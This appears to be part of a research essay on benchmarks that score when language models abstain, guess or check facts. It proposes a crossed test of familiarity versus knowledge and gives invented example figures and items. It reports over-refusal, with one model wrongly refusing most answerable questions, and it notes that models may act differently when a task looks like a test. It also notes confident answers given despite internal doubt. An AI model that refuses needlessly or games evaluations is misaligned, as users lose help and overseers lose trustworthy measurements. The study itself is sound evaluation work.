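Scoring questions in pairs is one way to avoid rewarding indiscriminate refusal. *Dr. No* (2026) reports "dual accuracy" on questions about images, a metric that gives credit only if a model answers the solvable version of a question and abstains on its unsolvable twin. A model that always answers or always abstains scores zero.

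### What current benchmarks leave out

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The model is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and a partly right answer or a refusal earns 0. This is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. The score is the average multiplied by 100. When the test came out, the best model scored 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36.

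Scores have risen a lot in a year, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. In early November 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, and the table shows how the penalty drops it below Gemini. The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones.

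| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong answers | about 22% | about 5% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

The last row is only a rescoring. Fable might have declined more often if the instructions had announced a penalty of 3.

The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right. It was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and works out at about 69% for Fable 5.1. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. So several of the strongest models guess more often than not when they don't know. But a low rate doesn't necessarily reflect good judgement. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from September, a tiny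 model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the older questions, at 1%. It probably declined to answer nearly every question it didn't get right.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. In the published results, which cover models from 2024 and 2025, a model's size made almost no difference to how often it abstained. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from.

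Most of those questions are unanswerable for anyone as they stand. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the benchmark has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. It therefore has no separate class for answerable questions that a particular model can't answer, which is where the familiar-unknown case belongs. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that spotting unanswerable questions and avoiding wrong answers require different signals, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

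*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests retrieval by taking questions that leading models could answer from the supplied documents and introducing faults such as contradictions or missing information. A refusal counted only if the model also named the right kind of fault. The best results were 73.0% with a single document (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). In the single-document test, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it wrongly refused over 60% of the answerable ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their instructions included a list of refusal codes, which signals that some questions may be faulty.

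None of the three benchmarks lets a model look anything up, and none varies familiarity while keeping knowledge fixed.

### A crossed test

A test of checking needs to vary familiarity and knowledge separately, give the model a way to look up the missing fact, and count how often it acts without doing so. It would have 100 items in each of three groups:

- familiar and known, where the model has met the name and can produce the fact;
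- familiar and unknown, where it has met the name equally often but never the fact;
- unfamiliar and unknown, where it has met neither.

The fourth combination, an unfamiliar name with a known fact, arises only when the question contains the answer, as when the title *Jane Austen's Letters* names the author. A few such questions would show whether a model looks things up merely because a name is unfamiliar.

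All the figures in this table are invented. The top row shows the result to be explained, and the other rows show what simpler habits would produce.

| | Familiar, known | Familiar, unknown | Unfamiliar, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked actions per 100 items | 90 | 60 | 15 |
| If only familiarity mattered | 90 | 90 | 15 |
| If only knowledge mattered | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| If the model were confident about everything | 90 | 90 | 90 |
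| If the model were cautious about everything | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The model lacks the fact in both of the last two columns, so the difference between them, 60 − 15 = 45 points, is due to familiarity. With 100 separate items in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points either way. Knowledge matters too, because among familiar names the model acts without checking 90 − 60 = 30 points less often when it lacks the fact. The model's behavior therefore depends to some extent on whether it has the fact, but when it doesn't, a familiar name still often leads it to act without checking.

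### Setting familiarity and knowledge

The training proposed at the start is the cleanest way to make a name familiar. It makes each invented name familiar to one copy of a model and unfamiliar to another. For the known items, both copies would read the same number of sentences, but some of those sentences would state the fact.

Researchers should confirm that the training did what they intended. Each copy should be able to tell names that appeared in its training from names that didn't, but having seen a name shouldn't help it guess the missing facts about that name. Researchers should also check that each copy can produce the facts it was taught, because models learn to recognise a fact before they can produce it.

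If researchers can't train a model, they could mention a name earlier in the conversation without saying anything useful about it, much as psychologists prime a cue. This test is weaker because the mention stays in the model's input, and a model may treat anything in its input as relevant.

To establish what the model knows, researchers can take away its tools, require an answer, and ask for each fact several times in different words. A fact counts as known if every answer is right and unknown if none is, and researchers should set aside the rest. They should allow the model as much reasoning as in the main test, because reasoning can recover facts that it fails to recall directly.

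Asking the model whether it knows is a poor substitute. Moon tried a score based on the probability a model assigned to its own answer being true, adjusted to match the model's accuracy on one set of questions. On another set, with a threshold of 0.75, the score did worse than giving the model the option to abstain.

### Counting real checks

The software that carries out a model's tool calls can record what the model did, regardless of any doubts it expressed. If the model writes "I'm not certain, but this should work" and then goes straight to the action, the action counts as unchecked. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that gave firm final answers after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning, so a model's stated doubts are a poor guide to what it will do.

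For each item, the researchers would look for a step that meets three conditions.

1. It came before the action.
2. It concerned the fact in question. Opening the documentation to read the installation notes doesn't check a function name.
3. It could have shown that the model was wrong.

A step can meet all three well before the action. An agent that listed a folder ten steps earlier doesn't need to list it again if nothing has changed. Asking the user or declining doesn't count as an unchecked action, but it should have its own column, because a model that stops asking for help is different from one that looks things up.

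A lookup is needless when the model already knows the fact. In the invented example, the model acted unchecked on 90 of the 100 known items, so it made at most 10 needless lookups. Whether 10 is too many depends on how the time and effort of a lookup compare with the harm of an error. A model that looked up everything would never act unchecked but would make 100 needless lookups, so a report of the test has to give the number of both unchecked actions and needless lookups.

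Repeating the test with different stated penalties would show whether the model takes the penalty into account. It should check more often before acting when the penalty for an error is 9 points than when it is 1. If it looks up a fact at the lower penalty but not at the higher one, something other than the penalty is affecting its decision.

### Items for code, tools and retrieval

The same three groups can be built for other kinds of task.

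| Task | Familiar, known | Familiar, unknown | Unfamiliar, unknown | What counts as a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: export a table with an invented library | Training text mentions the library and names the function | As many mentions, but never of the function | No mentions | Reading the installed documentation, or running the code before submitting it |
| Tools: switch off an option in a project built with an invented framework | Training text mentions the framework and says where it keeps its settings | As many mentions, but never of the location | No mentions | Listing the project's files before writing to one |
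| Retrieval: say when an invented company was founded | The search returns a page about the company with the year | The same page with the year deleted | A page about a different company | Searching again before giving a year |

In the code item, a trial run counts as a check because a failed call does no harm. A trial run is less safe in the settings item, because if the agent writes to a path that doesn't exist, many tools create a new file there and report success. Researchers who looked only for error messages would miss the mistake, so they need to compare the path with the project's real files.

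In the retrieval item, familiarity comes from the page rather than from training, so the item tests how text on the right subject affects the model. The edited page must not include details that narrow down the year, such as the founder's age, because a guess might then be reasonable. A further search should find the year for some companies and nothing for others. When the search finds nothing, the model should say so.

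### How the test can mislead

An invented name may turn out to be real. PhantomBench screened its names against a huge text collection, and package names can be checked against live registries, but no search covers everything. A missed real name puts an item the model knows something about into the group that is supposed to be unknown. Suppose 10 of the 100 unfamiliar items were real and the model acted unchecked on 9 of them. Only 6 of the 15 unchecked actions would come from the 90 invented items, or about 7 per 100. The estimated effect of familiarity would be 45 points instead of about 53.

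A model may also act differently when a task seems to be a test. Invented companies and half-empty projects look artificial, and the model may respond by looking everything up. All three counts would then fall towards zero, and familiarity would seem to make no difference. Comparing two copies of the model doesn't solve this, because both may respond this way. It would help to scatter the items among ordinary tasks and check whether the model looks up known facts much more often in the test than in everyday work.

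Once a test becomes well known, developers may train on its format, deliberately or not. A small model that Moon trained to decide when to answer under a stated threshold stopped abstaining when one line was added to the prompt. Artificial Analysis (2026) now varies the wording of the "I don't know" option in its Decision Index across ten phrasings and keeps part of the data private. Muhamed and colleagues generate new items for each round of testing. For the crossed test, the most convincing evidence would come from a kind of task the developer hadn't trained on, such as settings files for a model trained to look up library functions.

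Finally, a model can look something up and ignore the result. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models registered internally that a problem had no solution but still answered it. A lookup may likewise fail to change what a model does. To test this, researchers can run an item twice and move the settings file between runs, so that the same listing returns a different path. If the agent writes to the same path both times, the listing did not affect its action, which should count as unchecked.
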